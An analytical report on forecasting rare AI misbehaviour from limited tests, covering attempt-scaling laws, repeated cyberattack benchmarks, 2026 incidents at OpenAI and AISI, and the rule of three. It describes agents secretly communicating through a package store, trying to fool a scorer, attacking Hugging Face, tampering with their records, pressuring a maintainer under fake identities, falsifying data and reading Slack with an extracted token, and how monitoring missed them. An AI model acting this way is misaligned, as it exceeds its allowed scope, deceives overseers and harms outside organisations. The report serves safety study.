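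### How hard tasks determine the long run

After many attempts, average results across tasks depend on how many tasks have a very small chance of success per attempt. On any single task with a fixed chance p of success, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) began *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by asking why earlier studies had found that average results over many tasks improved much more slowly, following a power law. Under a power law, failure falls in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b, so each doubling of the attempts reduces it by the same factor.

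Schaeffer and colleagues checked both patterns in existing data from the Pythia models, which are openly published research models, working on 128 maths problems, and from attempts to jailbreak several commercial and open models with 159 harmful requests. On each individual problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The averages across problems or requests mostly followed power laws.

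Their theorem says that the average follows a power law with exponent b when the single-attempt success rates have a power-law density near zero. This means that, for small p, the density is proportional to p^(b − 1). The converse also holds under mild technical conditions, so a power law in the average implies this pattern among the hardest tasks. (They state the result for −log(pass@k), which is almost the same as the average failure rate once failures are rare.)

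After k attempts, the model has probably succeeded on most tasks where its chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and failed on most tasks where p is well below 1/k. After 1,000 attempts, for example, the remaining failures come mainly from tasks with p below about one in 1,000. The average failure rate therefore follows the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If that share is proportional to (1/k)^b, so is the failure rate.

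For a Beta distribution, the exponent b in the theorem equals the parameter a, which is 0.1 in the running example. To halve the failure rate, the model needs 2^(1/0.1), or 1,024, times as many attempts. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the exponent would be 1 and the model would need about twice as many attempts. Levi's fits to real maths and coding results gave an exponent of roughly 0.35, so each halving takes about seven times as many attempts.

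Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, was an exception in the jailbreaking data because its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded against this model within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no long tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline. If some tasks are truly impossible, the failure rate instead levels off at the share of such tasks.

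This makes it risky to extrapolate from a few attempts. Ten attempts per task provide a lot of information about tasks on which the model has at least a 10% chance of success, but very little about whether its chance on the others is one in 1,000 or zero. Suppose a model always succeeds on ten tasks out of 100. If it has no chance on the other 90, it will still have succeeded on only 10% of the tasks after 1,000 attempts at each. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance per attempt on each of the 90, it will have succeeded at least once on about 67% of the tasks. Even in this second case, there is a 41% chance that a test with ten attempts per task would show no successes on the 90, the same result as in the first case.

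Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, examined the usual way of extrapolating, which is to plot average results on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. They point out that the average failure rate may be the sum of two power laws, and that the term that is larger at first can shrink quickly, leaving a term that falls more slowly. A line fitted to the early attempts then follows the first term, even though the second determines the failure rate after many attempts. Ordinary line-fitting also treats the points as independent and equally precise, but they come from the same recorded runs and differ in precision.

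Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual tasks instead. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the error in the estimate by about a factor of ten. Kazdan and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, found that the method's binning of tasks gave too much weight to very hard ones, which would make forecasts of pass@k too low. They fitted a Beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures, and gave more attempts to the tasks that seemed hardest. When they compared forecasts with the results of 10,000 attempts per task, their method did at least as well as the earlier ones in every case they tested.

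Their method assumes that attempts at a task are independent and have the same chance of success, which excludes a model that learns from its failures. It also assumes that a Beta distribution describes the hard tasks reasonably well, although a small test provides little information about them. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear in benchmarks partly because designers choose tasks with a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more interested in striking patterns. Nobody chooses the opportunities for sabotage in a deployment this way, so they may not follow the same distribution.

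### Repeated attacks on the same targets

Two studies from 2026 ran AI agents repeatedly against fixed targets. Testers in both studies ordered the agents to attack, so the results show how consistent the agents' abilities are but don't measure how often a scheming model would choose to act or whether anyone would notice.

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, gave four models 100 runs each against a deliberately insecure server with three services to break into. None of the four was a leading model by then. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the smaller qwen2.5-coder:14b in 25.

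For three of the models, Erdem found no relation between the order of the runs and their results. This is roughly what we would expect from independent attempts with a constant chance of success. If qwen2.5-coder:14b had an independent 25% chance of full success on each run, it would have a 94% chance of at least one full success in ten runs. However, a test for a trend over time can miss other kinds of dependence, and a study with one target can't show how the chance varies between targets.

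Claude's success rate on one of the services fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50 because an overload at Anthropic made 91 of the 1,135 calls to the model fail, cutting short 39 of the 100 runs. The failed calls came in clusters. After one failure, the next call in the same run also failed 88% of the time, compared with 8% of calls overall. An earlier draft of the study wrongly counted these failures as the model refusing to continue.

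The overload is the closest thing in these studies to a shared cause that breaks independence. Suppose the chance of success on that service was 84% throughout the first half and 54% throughout the second. Five consecutive runs within one half would then all fail about 1% of the time, compared with 0.3% if every run had the average chance of 69%. A failing monitor could instead make successes cluster.

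Erdem's counts also show how attempts within a run depend on one another. The table compares the observed results with those expected from the three services' success rates if each break-in were independent.

| Model | All three, observed | All three, if independent | None, observed | None, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | 72% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
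| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 56% | 0% | 0.1% |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25% | 15% | 21% | 7% |

Only GPT-4o-mini's results look independent. The other three models succeeded on every service or on none more often than their success rates for each service would imply if the attempts were independent, because a run that ended early missed several services at once. The overload explains most of this for Claude, while Gemini and qwen2.5-coder:14b sometimes stopped early. If a scheming model's attempts within an episode behaved like this, treating them as independent would overstate the risk that at least one succeeds.

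The comparison between models is less reliable because Erdem accidentally ran Claude with a more random sampling setting, and the software that controlled the runs pushed models to continue when they got stuck. A scanning tool also kept some results from earlier runs. This saved time but, according to Erdem, did not change the number of steps the models took.

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used many targets but only two attempts at each. It tested five coding agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 13 Android apps. The agents attacked from another app on the victim's phone or remotely, with or without the target's source code. One app had no remote version, so there were 250 combinations of agent, app and conditions. An attack counted as a success if a hidden check found that it had violated one of the app's security properties.

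Over both attempts, 124 of the 500 runs (24.8%) succeeded. The successes were much more concentrated in particular combinations than they would have been if every combination had a 24.8% chance of success.

| | Both attempts succeeded | One succeeded | Neither succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 47 | 30 | 173 |
| Expected with an equal 24.8% chance | 15 | 93 | 141 |

The second attempt succeeded in 47 of 63 cases (75%) when the first had succeeded, but in only 14 of 187 (7%) when the first had failed. One failure lowered the estimated chance of success from about 25% to 7%, a steeper drop than from 10% to 5% in the Beta example.

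Repeatability also depended on the type of attack. After a first success, remote attacks succeeded again in 20 of 22 cases, while attacks from another app did so in 27 of 41. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to timing and set-up on the phone, which varied more between attempts. In a few cases, an attack succeeded only once because the model refused to continue on one attempt, or because a change in network settings made the attack possible on only one of them.

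When both attempts succeeded, the agent had found the same flaws both times in 42 of the 44 cases that Zhang and colleagues could check. Different agents also tended to find the same flaws. Three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, and without source code, all five agents succeeded remotely against the same two of the twelve apps. Switching models therefore doesn't necessarily make an attempt independent, because the flaws are in the target. This partly helps defenders, since repairing a few flaws would remove many of the successes.

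The 13 apps are not a random sample, and each appears many times in the results. Zhang and colleagues reported at least one success in 31% of combinations, with a 95% interval of 17% to 47% after allowing for the repeated apps. The successes are too concentrated to be explained by chance, but the degree of concentration could be quite different for other targets.

Two attempts per combination are also too few to determine what would happen over many attempts. The table compares three sets of assumptions, all of which match the overall success rate of 24.8%. The last two also match the numbers of combinations with two, one and no successes.

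| Assumption | 2 attempts | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination has a 24.8% chance | 43% | 94% | 100% |
| A third have a 76% chance, the rest have none | 31% | 33% | 33% |
| Chances follow a Beta(0.12, 0.36) distribution | 31% | 43% | 67% |

The observed 31% rules out the first assumption but doesn't distinguish between the other two, whose predictions differ by a factor of two after 1,000 attempts. Which of the two is right depends on the 173 combinations in which both attempts failed. Some may be impossible for these agents, while the agents may succeed at others once in fifty tries. Kazdan and colleagues' approach would use most of the additional runs on these 173 combinations, since a third attempt at a combination in which both attempts succeeded would add little information.

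## Whether failed attempts are noticed and whether instances learn from them

Repeated attempts are more dangerous if one instance can learn from another's failure, and less dangerous if somebody notices the failure and stops all the instances. Two incidents in July 2026 provide evidence on both points. In each, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test went on to act against real organisations outside it.

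The larger incident began at OpenAI, during a test called ExploitGym. Each task asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records, and they describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI also published a technical report.

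### A message board between isolated agents

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate instance with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. But they shared an internal store of software packages, and some found they could leave messages there. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

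The agents on the board were a small, unusual minority. OpenAI identified 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI had let them work for longer.

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack took part in it, although someone who picked a few agents at random would probably have seen ordinary work on the assigned tasks. On 11 July, the share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. That agent's success changed the input that the others received, which changed their chance of joining the attack. A forecast of aggregate risk based on isolated runs would have missed this effect.

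### Learning from another agent's failure

Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. In one case, an agent agreed to run an experiment that might crash its system beyond repair, and then went silent. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. The agents then became much more cautious about similar experiments.

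The agents also tried to find out how the program that scored their work operated. A single agent had almost no way to do this, because the scorer ran only after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down. On 9 July, a few agents near the end of their runs managed to get a signal back to the board after they had shut down. Further attempts on 10 July failed. On 11 July, an agent with technical help from about half a dozen others sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used this to plan more precise experiments.

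Wijk and colleagues judge that even a long-running agent of similar ability, working alone, probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones. They didn't test this experimentally, and they add that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal.

A simple example shows how much sharing could matter. Suppose a plan has five steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of getting any given step right. An isolated agent with one try at each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing the plan, so the chance that any of 50 isolated agents completes it is 0.05%. If the 50 agents share every success, each step can be solved by a different agent, and the chance of completing the plan is 97%. A test that ran the agents separately would give the same single-attempt score in both cases.

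Sharing also gives the defender more chances to detect a try, because the group needs about 50 tries on average to get through the five steps. If the agents try one at a time and the defender shuts down the whole group at the first detection, detecting 1% of tries cuts the chance of completing the plan from 97% to 61%, and detecting 10% cuts it to 3%. Shared learning raises s over time, but it also makes the result depend more on d.

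The real agents gained less from sharing than those in the example because they also shared their mistakes. Within hours of starting the board, they worked out how to produce the correct secret code for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check how they obtained the code. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so any of them could have got full marks by submitting the code, according to Wijk and colleagues. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around a check that didn't exist. They didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

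The agents also interfered with one another. Some overwrote others' work, and one accidentally posted under another's name. One agent wrongly predicted a wave of system resets and persuaded others to hurry their plans. These are familiar problems in any large group, and a more capable model might handle them better.

### What later agents inherited

An instance can still leave information for its successors when its run ends. The agent that had started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then organised the work of hundreds of others.

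Cleaning up after a detected attempt doesn't necessarily remove what the agents have learned. Agents had used an earlier message board in the same software store until OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, which erased all the messages. By the evening of 8 July, agents had set up new boards by a different method. OpenAI points out that it had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board. In rare cases, training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

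Later instances can therefore learn from earlier attempts through training, even if no message survives. If a failed attempt exposes the model, the developer might retrain it, which could remove the behaviour. But training that rewards an attempt nobody has noticed makes the next attempt more likely.

A different model can benefit too. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software store. Withdrawing the first model wouldn't have prevented this unless OpenAI had also found and removed the material.

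### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several opportunities to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet and fails | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, partly with information from a message board; around this time, an internal team sees some of this activity | None reported |
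| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run and its message board | Staff let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloads the software store, and staff discover that agents have taken control of it | OpenAI takes the store offline and pauses some tests |
| 7 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the store and blocked the known weaknesses | Tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks them out on 13 July |
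| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks the next day whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals new activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI starts to stop the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | OpenAI ends all use and training of the research model on 25 July |

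An unnoticed failure can help later attempts succeed if other instances can build on it. The formula s/(s + d) omits this effect because it treats unnoticed failures as harmless. The attempt on 8 May went unnoticed, but it left a file in the software store, and within days other agents were leaving notes for one another there. By 26 May, agents had managed what the agent on 8 May couldn't.

Staff had noticed something by the end of June. By 19 July they had done so four times, but only the last led them to stop the runs for good. Failing to act on what people notice can make d much lower than the rate at which they notice attempts. Suppose s is 1% and people notice 4% of attempts. If they stop the model every time they notice, d is 4% and the model's chance of succeeding before it is stopped is 20%. If they stop it only one time in four, d falls to 1% and that chance rises to 50%.

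The responders who investigated the alert on 27 June connected the activity to the message board. But when OpenAI dealt with the outage a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the board or what the communication meant, so for a while the agents shared information more effectively than the people watching them.

Anthropic had argued that a person would probably come across any large piece of unusual information that spread to hundreds of instances. At OpenAI, people did come across the first message boards, but agents still set up new ones and spread information to hundreds of others, which shows that finding the information isn't enough to stop it from spreading. The incident doesn't show that Anthropic would have missed the same thing, because it happened at a different company, whose research systems had less monitoring than its products.

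Hugging Face, on the other hand, noticed the intrusion and ended it within about two days, but it could only lock the agents out of its own systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI could have stopped the agents but didn't know they were involved. In the meantime, agents went on to attack OpenAI's own infrastructure, which finally triggered the alert on 19 July.

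### More traces and more to read

Hundreds of agents leave far more evidence than a single agent does. The volume of their activity caused the 4 July outage, which led to the most thorough response before the breach. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

If each of 700 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of triggering an effective response, the chance that at least one did so would be 97%. But the agents shared the same surroundings and gaps in monitoring, so having many of them raised the chance of an effective response less than this suggests. Most of the traces they left were useful only after somebody knew where to look.

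Even then, Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, because they had received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. The AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made frequent errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers saw no specific sign that the AI agents were deliberately deceiving them, but couldn't rule it out.

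Agents can also interfere with the evidence. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, easily spotted tests, but they note that more skilful tampering would be harder to see. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless those logs are separate from the transcripts.

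### The British runs

The second incident took place at AISI, which ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had to break into simulated networks, and AISI gave them open internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
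|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate attempts. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes. The maintainer refused the code. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

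The maintainer's refusal made the attempt fail, so careful people outside the test lowered s. But the refusal did not change d, because the maintainer could not stop the agent, which carried on. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated system, which also limited the damage. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

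Agents learned from one another here too. One left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and other material that later agents found and used. In a separate statement, OpenAI (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused access that another company's agent had left in public view. The two models had different developers and no shared training, so one agent doesn't need a common origin with another to benefit from its work. Because agents reused each other's work, the runs weren't independent, and the 21% for Mythos 5 might have been different if each run had started with no trace of the others.

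Detection went better at AISI than at OpenAI. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and within an hour staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They then searched the other runs and found the rest of the unsanctioned actions. This supports Anthropic's argument that catching a small share of attempts can be enough. But the search took place up to three days after the first actions, which would have been too late if any had been irreversible.

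### The cost of a slow response

The formula for success before detection ignores any delay in the response, during which the model can keep trying. The table shows the chance of at least one success during delays taken from the two incidents. It uses invented values of 100 independent attempts a day and a 0.1% chance of success for each.

| Delay | Example | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
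|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | AISI, from the alert to containment | 4 | 0.4% |
| 5.5 hours | OpenAI, from the alert on 19 July to the first shutdowns | 23 | 2% |
| 3 days | AISI, from the first actions to the alert | 300 | 26% |
| 22 days | OpenAI, from the alert on 27 June to the first shutdowns | 2,200 | 89% |

The 22 days include the pause in early July, which makes the last row a little too high. But that row also holds s constant. If the agents learn from each failure, later attempts are more dangerous than earlier ones, and a long delay adds more risk than the table shows.

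Even a few hours' delay in noticing an attack can matter. Once the agents could run their own code on one of Hugging Face's machines, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI has already studied that attack, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar one.

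### Agents in pursuit of a test score

Neither incident is a clear case of scheming. The agents at OpenAI seem to have been trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they had a hidden long-term goal. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of earlier runs. An AI model classified these motives, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check its work in detail. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

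The agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and some asked themselves whether the attack was ethical. This rarely changed what they did, although one agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. AISI can't yet say when the Mythos 5 agent in its own case understood that it was dealing with the real world.

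This difference in motive affects d. The agents at OpenAI tried to deceive an automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning, where a monitor could have found it. A scheming model would have a reason to keep its plans out of its reasoning and to avoid a message board that staff could read. It would probably be harder to detect, but it would also find it harder to share what it learned.

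The test conditions probably made the behaviour more common than it would be elsewhere. Both organisations had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure what the models could do. Many of OpenAI's tasks were probably impossible, and in some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

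After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, on some of the incident's records. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

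A hundredfold reduction is large, but its importance depends on the starting rate, and OpenAI's report gives only the ratio, not the two rates. If 2% of episodes involved such an act under test conditions, the rate in production would be 0.02%, or 200 in a million episodes of comparable work. Most customers don't ask for anything like ExploitGym, so the real rate could be far lower. The ratio also describes how often a model compromises infrastructure in this test, and may not hold for a group in which one agent's discovery can draw in hundreds of others.

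We know about the two incidents only because somebody eventually noticed them, so we can't use them to estimate d for a typical attempt. OpenAI has since searched millions of past runs and found earlier cases of cheating and unauthorised communication in training. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed.

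## What a test with few or no successes can show about rare ones

Many tests of misbehaviour record no cases, but this is much weaker evidence of a low rate after 100 runs than after a million. A tester who sees no cases can't conclude that the rate is zero, but can calculate how high it could be before finding none would be very surprising.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability p in each run and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

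(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a behaviour never appears in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. After 300 such runs the bound is 1%, and a rate of 1% would produce 10,000 cases in a million episodes. The true rate may well be zero, and a tester with other evidence that the behaviour is rare has no reason to expect 10,000 cases, but the 300 runs alone can't rule them out.

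For the same reason, a one-in-a-million behaviour has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 test runs, but would occur about ten times in ten million episodes.

| Runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases in a million episodes at that rate | Chance that a test of this size misses a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 99.97% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 99% |
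| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 5% |

Three million runs are affordable for short chat answers but not for long agent tasks. In AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, a median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, three million runs would cost about $500 million.

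The bound also depends on the runs being independent. If a tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 300 runs provide only 30 independent observations and the bound is about 10%. The bound applies only to the model tested. In the same AISI simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. More failures by Sol would have lowered the bound for Sol without providing any evidence about Astra.

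A small test can easily miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Astra before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo gave the model a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. At Astra's rate, a test of only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no cases.

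Apollo ran the task another 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification, or 150 cases in a million. At the earlier rate of 0.17%, Astra would have falsified data in about 34 of the 20,000 runs, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference.

Even so, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It had only three days to test, and across its tests Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Another 20,000 runs would halve the bound but wouldn't show how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

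### A dangerous kind of input that the test never contained

A model might have a tiny chance of misbehaving on every input, or a high chance on a rare kind of input that the test missed. In either case, the test would usually find no misbehavior. The line that Jones and colleagues fit through the highest test scores can't describe the rare kind of input, because the test didn't include it.

Let ε be the share of inputs that are dangerous. A test of m inputs contains mε of them on average, and a deployment of N inputs contains Nε. A forecast based on the test is likely to fail when mε is well below 1 and Nε is about 1 or more. The chance that the test contains no dangerous inputs is about e^(−mε), and the chance that the deployment contains at least one is about 1 − e^(−Nε). Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a chat model that usually refuses forbidden requests but would probably comply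 on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, and a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

In the earlier illustration of the method, extrapolating the line from a test of 1,000 inputs gave the worst of 100,000 inputs an elicitation probability of 1.7%. Suppose that one input in 20,000 is of a separate kind, with an elicitation probability of 90%. The test has a 95% chance of including no inputs of this kind, in which case the line is the same as if they didn't exist. The deployment of 100,000 inputs would contain five of them on average, which gives it a 99% chance of at least one case of misbehaviour.

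The rule of three requires no assumption about the pattern of the scores, so it doesn't fail in this way. By this rule, a test of 1,000 inputs that finds no dangerous ones is still consistent with up to about 300 dangerous ones in a deployment of 100,000. The line gives a much tighter forecast, but that forecast relies on the assumption that the test contained every kind of input that matters.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into parts to find which ones training the model could reduce. One part is noise from the particular inputs in the test. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model, and ranking the test scores differently can remove its average bias. The highest scores also may not follow a straight line, and this curvature can push the forecast up or down. A kind of input missing from the test always pushes the forecast down. Training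 can reduce both of these errors. But if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster given only common inputs can correct for a missing kind.

A test may closely resemble deployment on average and still not be close enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst scores, if the deployment is large enough. This is a reason for caution about Williams and colleagues' check on ChatGPT traffic, which showed that behaviours common enough to count had fairly similar rates in the test and in deployment.

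### Training a model to make its worst failures predictable

Since a better forecaster can't solve the problem, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. They randomly split a large set of inputs into a small set that stands in for the test and a large one that stands in for the deployment. They fit the line to the highest scores in the small set, measure how far its forecast is from the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error. They then repeat this with new splits and other sets of inputs.

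A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, for example if its scores on common inputs rose until the line reached the scores on rare inputs. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model with a fixed split and no protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore lets an input influence training only when this would lower the input's own score.

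The method was tried in two settings where the rare kind of input was usually missing from the test but present in the deployment. In a password game, a small language model was told never to reveal a password, and each input was an attempt to extract it. A few inputs contained text that a program had optimised against the model. In the other setting, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and a few layouts were full of traps. The main comparison was with direct training, which simply lowers the risk on the same inputs.

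| | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that are the rare kind | 0.32% | about 0.15% |
| Average number in the test | 0.14 of 44 | 0.15 of 96 |
| Average number in the deployment | 2.9 of 891 | about 3 of 1,920 |
| Reduction in squared error, new method | about 60 times | 14 times |
| Reduction, direct training | under 6 times | 15 times |
| Reduction, new method plus a correction to the forecast | about 75 times | 52 times |
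| Reduction, direct training plus the same kind of correction | under 6 times | 26 times |

The password results are stronger than the grid results. The new method and direct training made the model about equally safe, each lowering the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, but only the new method made the remaining risk much easier to forecast. On the grid, the new method improved the agent's performance more than direct training did, but it had no forecasting advantage until Schwarzer and Niekum corrected the forecasts.

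The results also varied with the model and the prompts. A first attempt with an 8-billion-parameter model reduced the error by a factor of only 1.44. With new attacks and stronger instructions to keep the password secret, the factor was at least 131 at all four model sizes. On toxic prompts from real users, the first training runs ruined the models' replies. Gentler training kept the replies normal, reduced the error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

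The password score covered only the first part of each answer, so a model could have lowered it by leaking the password later. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer answers from each of several versions of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its answers, and the trained versions never leaked it. By the rule of three, each trained version's leak rate on such inputs is probably below 0.04%.

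The main limitation is that the training inputs must include the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum drew some of their simulated tests only from the mildest attacks, and the method still worked, but they had included the harsher attacks in the simulated deployments used for training. They evaluated the models only on kinds of input used in training. A developer who doesn't know what might trigger scheming can't deliberately include the trigger, and a random collection of inputs large enough to contain it may not exist before release.

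They also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk. This would be a serious problem with a scheming model, which might learn to lower the score while keeping its goal. They also point out that provoking severe failures during an evaluation could be dangerous. Importance sampling requires testers to provoke many of these failures, but this method doesn't.

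### A simulation of 54,218 coding tasks

Developers can also reduce the bound by testing on a much larger number of realistic tasks. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used a method like Williams and colleagues' on 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new final turn for every conversation. A language model simulated the tools, and a monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

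Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data from cloud storage without asking. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
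| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 | 73 |
| Rate | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| 95% interval for the rate | 0.043% to 0.088% | 0.106% to 0.169% |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports roughly half as many flags for Astra as for Sol. The observed drop is 53%, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The interval is calculated from OpenAI's counts and treats the tasks as independent. A test of 1,000 tasks would probably have found no more than one flag for Astra and one or two for Sol, far too few to compare them.

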